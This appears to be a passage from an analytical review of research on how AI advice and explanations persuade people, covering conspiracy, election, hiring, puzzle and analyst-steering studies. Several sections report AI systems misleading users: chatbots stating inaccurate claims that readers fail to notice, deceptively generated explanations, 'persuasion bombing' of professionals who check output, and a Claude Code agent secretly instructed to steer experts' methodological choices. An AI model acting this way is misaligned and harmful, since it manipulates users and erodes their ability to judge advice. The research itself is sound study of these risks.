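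Trust in AI had a modest effect. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. But the AI still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average. They also cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025), in which believers' views changed by a similar amount when they thought they were talking to a human expert. Together with the large drop in persuasion when the AI gave no evidence, this result makes deference an unlikely explanation for most of the effect, though alone it would be compatible with deference to any expert.

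### Why facts matter here and not on the footbridge

These results seem to conflict with the footbridge and laptop experiments, in which people followed a bare recommendation about as readily as a full argument. The most likely explanation is that the advisers gave people different kinds of new information. The footbridge arguments restated facts from the dilemma, so people learned only the adviser's verdict. Someone who believes the moon landings were fake already knows that most authorities disagree, so another verdict adds little. But that person may never have heard about the rod in the flag.

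One result counts against this explanation. Costello and colleagues found that believers who had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as everyone else, even though they should have learned less from the AI. Perhaps they had heard general objections but no answer to their own evidence. A proper test would compare the effect of giving people surprising facts about a moral dilemma with the effect of giving them only a verdict.

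The political chatbots' recommendations were also less informative because the chatbots were advocates. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A chatbot assigned to support Nawrocki will do so whether or not he is the better candidate, so a voter should judge him by its arguments and give its support no weight. People who asked AdviceAI about a laptop had no reason to think that someone had chosen its answer in advance, so they could reasonably treat its recommendation as evidence.

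However, advocacy can't explain the conspiracy results, because people in the standard conversations thought the AI was neutral. If they had given a neutral AI's verdict much weight, learning that it intended to persuade them should have greatly reduced its influence. Among people who were told this, belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could, however, have missed a reduction in the AI's influence of up to about 6 points.

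Settled opinions may matter too. A committed voter has years of reasons to weigh against an adviser's recommendation, while someone new to a dilemma has few. In Lin and colleagues' experiment before the 2024 American presidential election, chatbots supporting Kamala Harris and Donald Trump pushed preferences only about 3 points apart, compared with 10 points in Canada and Poland, perhaps because Americans had firmer views of two familiar candidates. But firmer views would make people harder to move by any means, so they don't explain why facts in particular made such a difference.

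The conversational format probably explains less. A dialogue lets an AI answer objections, which might make its reasons more persuasive than they would be in a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction. In the second conspiracy experiment, which had 903 participants, a single message tailored to the believer's theory kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect. A written argument can therefore change minds without dialogue if it contains the right facts.

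### False facts also persuade

People who respond to facts may be weighing each claim, or they may just be impressed by the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues say in their 2026 study that they can't tell from their data which is happening.

The conspiracy experiment suggests that persuasion didn't depend only on the number of claims. When the AI gave shorter replies, it made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. If each claim reduced belief by 0.3 points, in line with the effect per claim in the political experiments, the shorter replies should have reduced belief by about 2.5 points less than the standard ones. They reduced it by nearly 3 points more, and the interval for the difference makes it unlikely that they were more than 1.5 points less effective. The researchers counted claims differently across the experiments, so the comparison is rough, but a few relevant facts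 seem to have been enough to persuade people.

Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitudes based on careful thought are more durable, so how long the effects last is another clue. Conspiracy beliefs remained lower two months after the original conversations, while the effect of AI on political opinions in the 2026 study fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This might mean that conspiracy believers had thought harder about the evidence, or that people hear new arguments about government policy much more often than about the moon landings. The AI's effects also lasted at least as well as those of human persuaders, which they probably wouldn't have done if its list of claims had merely overwhelmed people.

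Even people who weigh arguments carefully can be misled by false claims they can't check. The instructions that made political chatbots most persuasive also made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to provide facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When they told another model to make up information, it didn't become significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

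Better evidence comes from readers' failure to notice inaccurate claims in the 2026 study. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

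The election experiments show the same problem. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In Canada and Poland, those chatbots appeared no less persuasive than their opponents' chatbots. In Canada, the chatbot for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, moved people 5.2 points towards him, while the chatbot for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, moved them 4.6 points towards Carney. In Poland, the figure was 5.2 points for both candidates.

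Many of these people were probably persuaded by reasons in the sense used here, since they judged that the claims supported the conclusion. But they relied on the chatbot for the claims. Someone who gives up the theory that the moon landing was faked after hearing about the rod in the flag has responded to a good reason. Unless she looks it up, though, she is relying on the chatbot's word that the rod existed, and an invented detail might have persuaded her just as well.

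## Whether reasons help people catch wrong advice

Unlike a bare recommendation, reasons give people something new to check, such as whether the flag on the moon had a rod in it. If people do check reasons, then getting them should make people better at telling good advice from bad.

*Overreliance* means following AI advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is ignoring advice that is right. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) place the two at either end of a spectrum of trust. Someone who rejected every recommendation would never over-rely, so a fair test has to count both mistakes. The simplest measure is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

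People usually show some gap even without reasons, because they know things themselves. Marta would have doubted a bare "replace it" if she already had a cheap repair quote. Reasons help only if they widen the gap. Suppose an AI system advises on yes-or-no questions, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. These invented figures compare a bare recommendation with two kinds of reasons:

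| | Recommendation alone | Reasons that only persuade | Reasons that help people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People follow right advice | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| People follow wrong advice | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 40% of the time | 58% | 56% | 68% |

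The reasons in the middle column raise agreement by ten points whether the advice is right or wrong, so people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they still make more correct decisions overall, because most of the extra advice they follow is right. When agreement rises equally for right and wrong advice, accuracy changes by that rise multiplied by (2p − 1), where p is the share of advice that is right. At 80%, accuracy rises by 10 × 0.6, or 6 points. If the AI is right less than half the time, the same reasons lower accuracy.

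If an experiment reports only accuracy, reasons can therefore look like a safeguard when they only made people more compliant, as may have happened in the used-car experiment. Experiments that report right and wrong advice separately have often found a pattern like the one in the middle column, as the Theta experiment did. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar 2021 result from researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft, who found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

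### Screening innovation proposals

Most of these experiments gave unfamiliar tasks to volunteers, who might check the advice less carefully than people with relevant experience. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage proposals. One group worked without AI, another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

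Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that experienced evaluators assessed real entries in a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve. A decision counted as "wrong" if a panel of experts disagreed with it, and nobody yet knew which projects would succeed.

The recommendation alone had a large effect. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the research, reports that evaluators who never saw the model's recommendations agreed with it 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% in both groups that saw them. If the groups were otherwise alike, seeing the recommendation reversed a little under half of the decisions that would have gone against it (21 of the 46 percentage points).

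Agreement was about the same in the two AI groups, so the rationales can't have changed it much overall. They mainly affected how evaluators responded to recommendations to reject. Wright reports that evaluators who read a rationale were particularly likely to follow these recommendations and rejected substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced. According to Okoone, they also advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected. Rejecting a good proposal is arguably the worse error in early screening, because evaluators can still reject a poor proposal in a later round but can't bring back a good one.

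The researchers' account of decision quality changed between versions. According to their 2025 abstract, both AI groups outperformed evaluators working alone, and rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. In the later version that Wright quotes, bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with rationales did not. This doesn't necessarily mean that rationales made decisions worse, because one AI group can differ reliably from the unaided evaluators and the other fail to, even when the two AI groups hardly differ from each other. In both versions, adding rationales didn't improve decisions.

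Lane and colleagues think evaluators stopped checking. They found that agreement depended on how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria, and they conclude that evaluators treated a coherent rationale as a sign that the verdict was sound. In the words Wright quotes, rationales worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

But evaluators could have made the same mistakes even if they checked every reason the model gave. Suppose the model recommends rejecting a plan for cheap water filters because it doesn't explain who will distribute them. The evaluator confirms that the plan leaves out this relevant detail and rejects it. The experts may have noticed the same gap and thought the idea worth advancing anyway. Early-stage proposals nearly always have real gaps, so a model that recommends rejection can usually cite one, and checking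 that the gap exists won't reveal that the model gave it too much weight.

### Reasons that omit what the user knows

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people resist selective reasons when they know exactly what is missing. In the study, 752 people played hiring managers. Each participant studied ten past hiring decisions and then predicted the outcome for 40 candidates. They made a first decision alone, saw an AI recommendation, and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

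For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, from 1 to 5, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn in an interview. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

The missing rating mattered more than either of the others. The chance that a candidate was hired depended on a weighted score:

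score = 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

Two extra points of personality fit were therefore worth as much as three extra points of education. In one example, the AI recommended against a candidate with little education because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and much more education. That comparison is accurate and easy to check against the past cases, but it could still lead to the wrong decision if the earlier applicant interviewed badly and the new candidate interviewed well.

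Some participants saw a spinning symbol while the AI was "thinking", and then the recommendation with no reasoning. Others read one or three lines of reasoning before the recommendation appeared.

| | Recommendation alone | One line of reasoning | Three lines of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when participants also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
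| Rise in accuracy between the two stages | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants agreed with the AI less once they had private knowledge. But the agreement of those who read the AI's reasoning fell only about three-quarters as much as that of those who didn't. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made people trust the AI too much and rely less on what they knew.

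The reasoning seems to have given participants no new information, since it restated ratings that were already on the screen and reflected in the recommendation. Participants who moved further towards the AI after reading the reasoning may have counted education and experience twice. They may also have decided that the AI was more competent than they had assumed, which would be sensible in the first stage but much less so in the second. The number of arguments made almost no difference, so people weren't simply impressed by quantity.

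The accuracy figures may overstate the harm. They measure how much each group improved from the first stage to the second, and Chen and colleagues say that reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first stage, which would leave them less room to improve. Part of the three-point difference between the first and last columns could therefore be due to their higher starting accuracy.

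The model's raw reasoning was also too long to show participants, so for the longer version the researchers instructed a model to condense it into three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the decision were still open. This removed much of what might have helped, because raw reasoning often includes doubts, dead ends and second thoughts. Chen and colleagues suggest that such signs of uncertainty could help users judge when an AI is unreliable. Participants instead read something closer to a one-sided case presented as deliberation. The result is relevant to commercial chatbots, which often show condensed reasoning too, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if people saw the doubts.

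### False reasons

Participants in the hiring task could see that the AI's facts were correct, but a reason is harder to check when it depends on facts the reader doesn't know. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* tested such reasons on 1,192 people, who rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. To measure the effect of adding a deceptive explanation, the researchers gave some participants only a deceptive "true" or "false" label and gave others the label with the explanation.

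GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing a sentence that began "This is false because" or "This is true because". For a true headline, completing "This is false because" gave a deceptive explanation, and completing "This is true because" gave an honest one.

If a model can argue equally convincingly for either answer, a convincing reason is no evidence that its answer is right. Checking the logic doesn't help if the premise is invented, as when an explanation says that a headline about a fire on a city's metro is false because the city has no metro, when in fact it has one. Readers do notice absurd reasons, such as ones about fortune-telling squirrels, but spotting those takes only common knowledge.

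### Confident wrong answers

This kind of error can also happen without deception, because ordinary chatbots state invented facts confidently. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked about small visual details in films, such as what colour the team wears in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose the questions because the model they used nearly always got them wrong. Participants could answer or say that they didn't know.

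Among people with no money at stake, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with access to it answered 9.2% correctly. People with the AI also almost never admitted ignorance: in one experiment, the share of responses that did so fell from 32% to 2%. In another, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

People seem to have copied the advice almost every time. In four of the experiments, the AI's answers came from a fixed set of 18, three for each question. One of the 18 was right, and another was partly right because it described a white and red uniform as white with dark blue trim. Copying every answer would therefore have given a score between 6% and 11%, depending on how the researchers marked the uniform answer. In the three experiments behind the 9.2% figure, the groups that had AI advice and no money at stake scored between 7% and 10.5%.

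These experiments don't test whether reasons help, because no group saw the same answers with more or less support. Most of the advice asserted an answer and added details that didn't support it. A few answers contained something like a reason, such as the claim that a crocodile on the pirate ship's bow suited the film's Egyptian setting. The results do show how far people will follow a wrong recommendation that has almost no support.

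The participants' deference may have been reasonable even though it turned out badly, because they had no way of knowing that the tool was unreliable. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested some leading chatbots on the same questions, the chatbots often got all but the hardest one right, so someone used to them had good reason to expect a correct answer. The researchers still say that people's behaviour can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable.

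In one experiment, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying they didn't know. The reported rates imply that over six questions, people without AI lost about 3 cents on average, while people with AI lost about 36 cents. The payments made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payments, and their accuracy with AI rose from about 11% to 16%.

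### Wrong answers with a short rationale

Film trivia is difficult to check without watching the film, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that people could check in their heads. If three printers take three minutes to print three posters, how long would 100 printers take to print 100 posters? The answer is three minutes, because each printer prints one poster, but many people think of 100. Their seven puzzles were like this one, with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a moment's thought.

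In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale in both cases. People consulted it about half the time. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time.

People working alone answered 46% of the puzzles correctly. People who could consult the chatbot answered 71% correctly when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never asked for help. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, reading a right answer raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points and reading a wrong one lowered it by about 27. People who had the chatbot were about 12 points more confident, although around half its answers were wrong.

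The rationales may explain little of the 13-point gap between how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones. Someone who has already solved the puzzle will accept a right answer and reject a wrong one without reading the rationale. Because every answer came with a rationale, the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more or fewer mistakes without one. It does show that a short rationale isn't enough to make most people notice an error they could have found in under a minute.

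Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which they define as accepting an AI's answer without critical evaluation and adopting it as one's own. This is a stronger claim than saying that people defer, since people can defer knowingly and for good reasons. The follow rates can't distinguish the two. A participant who thought a chatbot was right about puzzles 95% of the time might deliberately copy its answers.

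### The cost of checking

One theory is that whether reasons help depends on how the effort of checking compares with the effort of doing the task. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Vasconcelos discusses an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the summary by reading the passage or by working through the explanation. Both were equally hard, so she wasn't surprised that they accepted the AI's answer. She argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

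The idea can be written as a rule. If checking would reliably reveal an error, it is worth doing when

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × loss from following wrong advice

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the advice is wrong, and a mistake would cost her $20. Checking is worthwhile if it takes less than $2 worth of effort. If she sees only a recommendation, and redoing the task would take $5 worth of effort, she should defer. She should check if the AI gives an explanation that takes only $1 worth of effort to check, but not if the explanation is as long and difficult as the task. If she thinks the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth no more than 40 cents to her, so she won't read even the easier explanation.

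The rule helps explain several results. Paying people for accuracy raises their loss from a mistake, and in the film experiments it made them rely less on the AI. Trust lowers the perceived chance of error, and Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Their puzzles were easy to check, but someone who doesn't expect a mistake sees little point in checking.

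Feedback should correct that expectation. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people became far more likely to override wrong answers when Shaw and Nave paid them for accuracy and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so either could have caused the improvement. Even with both, wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

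To help people catch wrong advice, an explanation must be easy to check, and the check must be able to expose the mistake. Suppose an AI says that 8,633 isn't a prime number because it equals 89 × 97. One multiplication can confirm this, whereas finding those factors by hand could take two dozen divisions. If the AI had made up the factors, the same multiplication would show it. The hiring rationale was also easy to check, but checking it didn't expose the problem, which was in a rating that the rationale left out.

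*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses earlier experiments to measure what information an explanation adds to what the person already has. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, explanations helped little. The reanalysis suggests this was because they gave people almost no information that complemented their own judgement. Most readers can already tell whether a review is favourable. When people tried to detect deception, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions, which is a counterexample to the idea that explanations only ever make people more compliant.

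Language models may have made this kind of improvement harder, because their explanations can be easy to follow without being easy to verify. PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*, an automated summary of a recent experiment, reports that persuasive explanations increased people's reliance on an AI system without significantly improving their accuracy. More persuasive explanations may also have made people worse at recognising when the system was right.

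A chatbot can also make its advice harder to check by arguing for it. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes work on "persuasion bombing", in which professionals who tried to validate a model's output met further attempts to persuade them. Each new argument gives the user more to verify, so giving in may become easier than checking.

How easy it is to check advice also depends on who does the checking. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and laypeople looked at images of skin. Explanations of the AI's recommendations could do more harm than good in some situations. The account based on the effort of checking predicts different difficulties for the two groups. If an explanation mentions an irregular border on a mole, both can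 look for it. A physician also has some idea how often harmless moles have irregular borders, while a layperson can confirm that the border is irregular but still not know how much that should count.

The knowledge that makes advice easy to check usually comes from having done the task. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) warns that organisations may end up with people who are skilled at using AI output but lack the judgement to recognise when it is wrong, because AI has taken over the junior work that used to teach them. This is a prediction, not a measured effect. If it is right, future evaluators may have to take on trust the kinds of reasons that experienced evaluators can check today.

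## What people say moved them, and what records of use show

Researchers can study why a person followed an AI's advice by asking the person or by looking at what they typed, clicked and did. Both methods can cover professional work and private decisions that are hard to study in a laboratory. In one trial with professional analysts, researchers measured the AI's influence and then compared it with the analysts' own explanations.

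### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

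The analysts faced four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip. The table lists the options described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) and the rates that Obozrevatel, a Ukrainian news site, gives for each decision.

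| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the option their agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or weight farms by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for existing differences between farms, or compare their changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled in the service | 81% |

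On average, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. So in at least 72% of decisions, the same analyst would have made the opposite choice if the coin flip had gone the other way.

These choices can determine the answer. Suppose the cooperative had only two farms, one that produces 900 tonnes and gains 1% from the service, and another that produces 100 tonnes and gains 9%. Counting the farms equally gives an average gain of 5%, which is above the board's threshold. Weighting them by production gives 1.8%, which is below it. Both figures are correct, but the first is the average gain per farm and the second is the gain in the cooperative's total output.

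When analysts had taken a side before the agent gave its view, they switched 60% of the time if it argued for the other option and 6% of the time if it agreed with them. These percentages probably come from few cases. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that the agent stated its side first in 77% of decisions, which would leave only about 46 of the 200 where the analyst spoke first. If the agent opposed about half of those, the 60% has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The difference between 60% and 6% is still far too large to be due to chance.

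A fifth coin flip set which final recommendation the agent would favour, and the agent had less influence here. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. With about 25 analysts on each side, this 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 27 points. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, says that the effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, so neither result would be significant.

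By that stage the analysts had their own estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so they needed the agent's opinion less. But the agent had already influenced the choices behind the estimate. In an unplanned analysis by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few recommendations to predict, but the two-farm example shows why a connection between the flips and the recommendations is likely.

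The researchers also looked at how often analysts recommended a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. This comes closer to testing deference, because an analyst who finds a gain of only 1% and still recommends extending the service, as the agent suggested, has given the agent's view more weight than her own estimate. The agent's lean raised the rate by an estimated 23 points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.110). The agent also gave reasons, so an analyst might have accepted an argument for going beyond the estimate.

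### What the borrowed arguments show

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices after the task, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Of those who completed the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Forgetting can't explain much of this, since the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately.

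People who repeat the agent's arguments may not have been persuaded by them. Suppose the agent recommends weighting farms by production because the board cares about the cooperative's total output. One analyst thinks about what the board needs and agrees. Another accepts the weighting because the agent has been competent so far, and repeats the sentence about total output when someone asks her to justify it. A third has no preference between the two methods and takes the one the agent is ready to program. All three might give the same justification, but only the first was persuaded by it. The third may not have deferred either, because he had no view to change.

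The trial can't separate analysts who were persuaded from those who deferred, because the agent always argued for its option. No group received a recommendation without arguments, or the arguments for both sides without a recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept this, and write that participants let the agent's lean settle most of the analysis "whether they were persuaded or went along". TecnoAndroid similarly defends the analysts, arguing that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual independence.

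Some overlap in arguments would occur even without the agent's influence. Specialists know the standard argument for comparing changes over time, so an analyst who had never spoken to the agent might give it too. Shared training is less likely to explain near-identical wording, but such wording shows only where the words came from. A new case would be a better test, as with Colin's and Marta's dishwashers. If the next client were a charity that wanted to help the average smallholder, an analyst who had understood the point about total output should now count the farms equally, while one who had only borrowed the sentence might weight them by production again.

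The analysts' behaviour during the task is more suggestive. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and that the agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option. An analyst who never hears the case for the other option can still find the agent's reason good, but she hasn't compared it with anything, and judging the reasons is mostly a matter of comparing them when both methods have good arguments.

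The 15% figure is easy to overinterpret. When asked why they measured yield per hectare, professionals will normally give a methodological reason, just as they would if a junior colleague had suggested the measure. Leaving out the agent doesn't mean they deny that it influenced them. The 52% figure comes from a more direct question, but that question was about the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest. An analyst who compared her estimate with the board's threshold and drew the obvious conclusion could reasonably call the recommendation her own, but she would be overlooking how the agent had helped to produce the estimate.

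However, Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced people who claimed the recommendation as their own about as much as it influenced those who gave the agent the leading role. The comparison gives no sign that people who felt independent were influenced less, though with only about 25 people in each group, it could have missed a fairly large difference.

IT之家 also reports that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably changed the effect. Expertise did make a difference in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data analysis with an AI agent. Experts broke plans into parts, steered the agent and questioned its output, while novices pasted in what it produced and accepted it. But this helped the experts get a valid result that they could understand and defend. Looking for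 errors doesn't help anyone choose between two valid methods because, as KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for errors would find nothing wrong with either choice.

The trial also can't measure overreliance, because both options were defensible and no analyst could be wrong to follow the agent. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, examine similar decisions where one option is wrong. They asked 11 language models to write code for predicting risk, including the risk that a child would come to the attention of social services again after an initial report. In past cases, some children received help after the report, which lowered their later risk. A risk model trained on those records without accounting for the help will rate similar children as safe to leave without help.

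When the request didn't mention this problem, none of the six older models' child welfare answers dealt with it, and only 23% of the five newer models' did. In 57% of the newer models' answers, the text acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code didn't account for this correctly. Someone who read only the explanation might find it well informed and still end up with a program that predicts the wrong thing. Zhang and Coston didn't test how people responded to these answers, but if analysts accepted them as readily as the methods in the farming study, they would be accepting errors.

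Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent steers its users. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, in a field new to the participants, and nearly a third of them had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after 17 participants had started.

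Agents also favor certain options without being instructed to. KIberblick reports that in a check without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts follow the agent, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, whether they deferred to it or were persuaded by the same one-sided arguments.

Following the agent may also have been a sensible choice for each analyst. Mediafax reports that six of the 11 people who chose to work without it made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it, and that those 11 took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The 11 were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain all of the difference. But an analyst who had watched it write sound code for half an hour had some reason to trust its advice on weighting.

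### Why people's own accounts mislead

People can be confident but wrong about why they chose something. The classic paper on this is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

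Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their judgements and rely instead on general ideas about which causes are plausible, such as the knit or sheerness of the stockings. They cited experiments in which outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same causes that participants gave. People's accounts are therefore right only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

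This makes self-reports particularly unhelpful for telling deference from persuasion by reasons. A good argument is a plausible cause of a professional's decision, so an analyst will cite it whether it convinced her or she just went along with the agent. "The agent recommended it" is a less respectable explanation for an expert to give, and she might not think of it even if it was the real one. The shoppers' mistake was easy to demonstrate because position among the stockings was clearly irrelevant. It is harder to show that an analyst is mistaken, since the argument she repeats may well have convinced her.

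People also seem to underestimate how much AI advice affects them. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel and colleagues asked participants in an early experiment on trolley dilemmas whether they would have made the same judgement without the chatbot's advice. About 80% said yes, although the advice had clearly influenced the group's judgements as a whole.

Those two findings don't necessarily conflict. Suppose that half of people would approve of a sacrifice without advice, 60% approve after advice in favour, and 40% approve after advice against. The advice needs to have changed the judgement of only one person in ten in each group, so 80% could truthfully deny that it influenced them. As the gap between the groups grows, fewer people can truthfully deny it. In the later footbridge experiment, opposite recommendations given without reasons produced a 54-point gap in approval. Whatever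 people would have said without advice, those recommendations must have changed at least 27% of judgements on average across the two groups. If 80% of those participants had denied any influence, some of them would have been wrong.

Such arithmetic can show that some people have misjudged an adviser's influence, but not which people or what kind of influence they missed. Marta could fairly say that the chatbot hadn't decided for her, but she might have repaired her old machine if she hadn't read its argument. People persuaded by reasons may deny an adviser's influence because the conclusion feels like their own, while people who defer may not notice, or may not like to admit, that they relied on the adviser. The users of AdviceAI who said it had not affected their answers could have belonged to either group.

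Turner concludes from the analysts' trial that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence. That seems right, both for surveys and for the statements about AI use that some journals and employers require. For example, a person can accurately disclose that an AI wrote the code without realising that it also chose the method.

### What conversation logs record

Chat logs record what people typed at the time, so they don't depend on what people remember or how they want to appear afterward. But they leave out most of what people thought. Colin's and Marta's logs would look the same, because Marta did her checking outside the chat.

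Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) counts visible signs of careful use in a sample of 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Users refined or built on Claude's earlier answers in about 86% of the conversations, but questioned its reasoning in fewer than one in five. Questioning was about three percentage points less common when Claude produced something such as a document or program, even though users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations. A polished result may discourage people from asking how Claude arrived at it. But users can also test a program by running it, which wouldn't appear in the conversation log.

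Conversations in which users refined Claude's answers were over five times as likely as other conversations to include questions about its reasoning. Refining answers doesn't necessarily make people more critical, since longer conversations give users more chances to object, and people who care about a task are likely to both refine answers and question them.

Users might also not object because they know they are talking to a chatbot. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

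When Tomaino and his colleagues asked people about this, many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it. He thinks they were more open to the AI's case because they argued back less. The finding differs from most of the experiments with labels, where a message had about the same influence whether it was attributed to an AI or a human. Many of those experiments used a single written message, so people had no one to argue with. The finding also means that a user in a log who doesn't object may agree with the AI's reasons, be deferring to it, or think that objecting to a machine is a waste of time.

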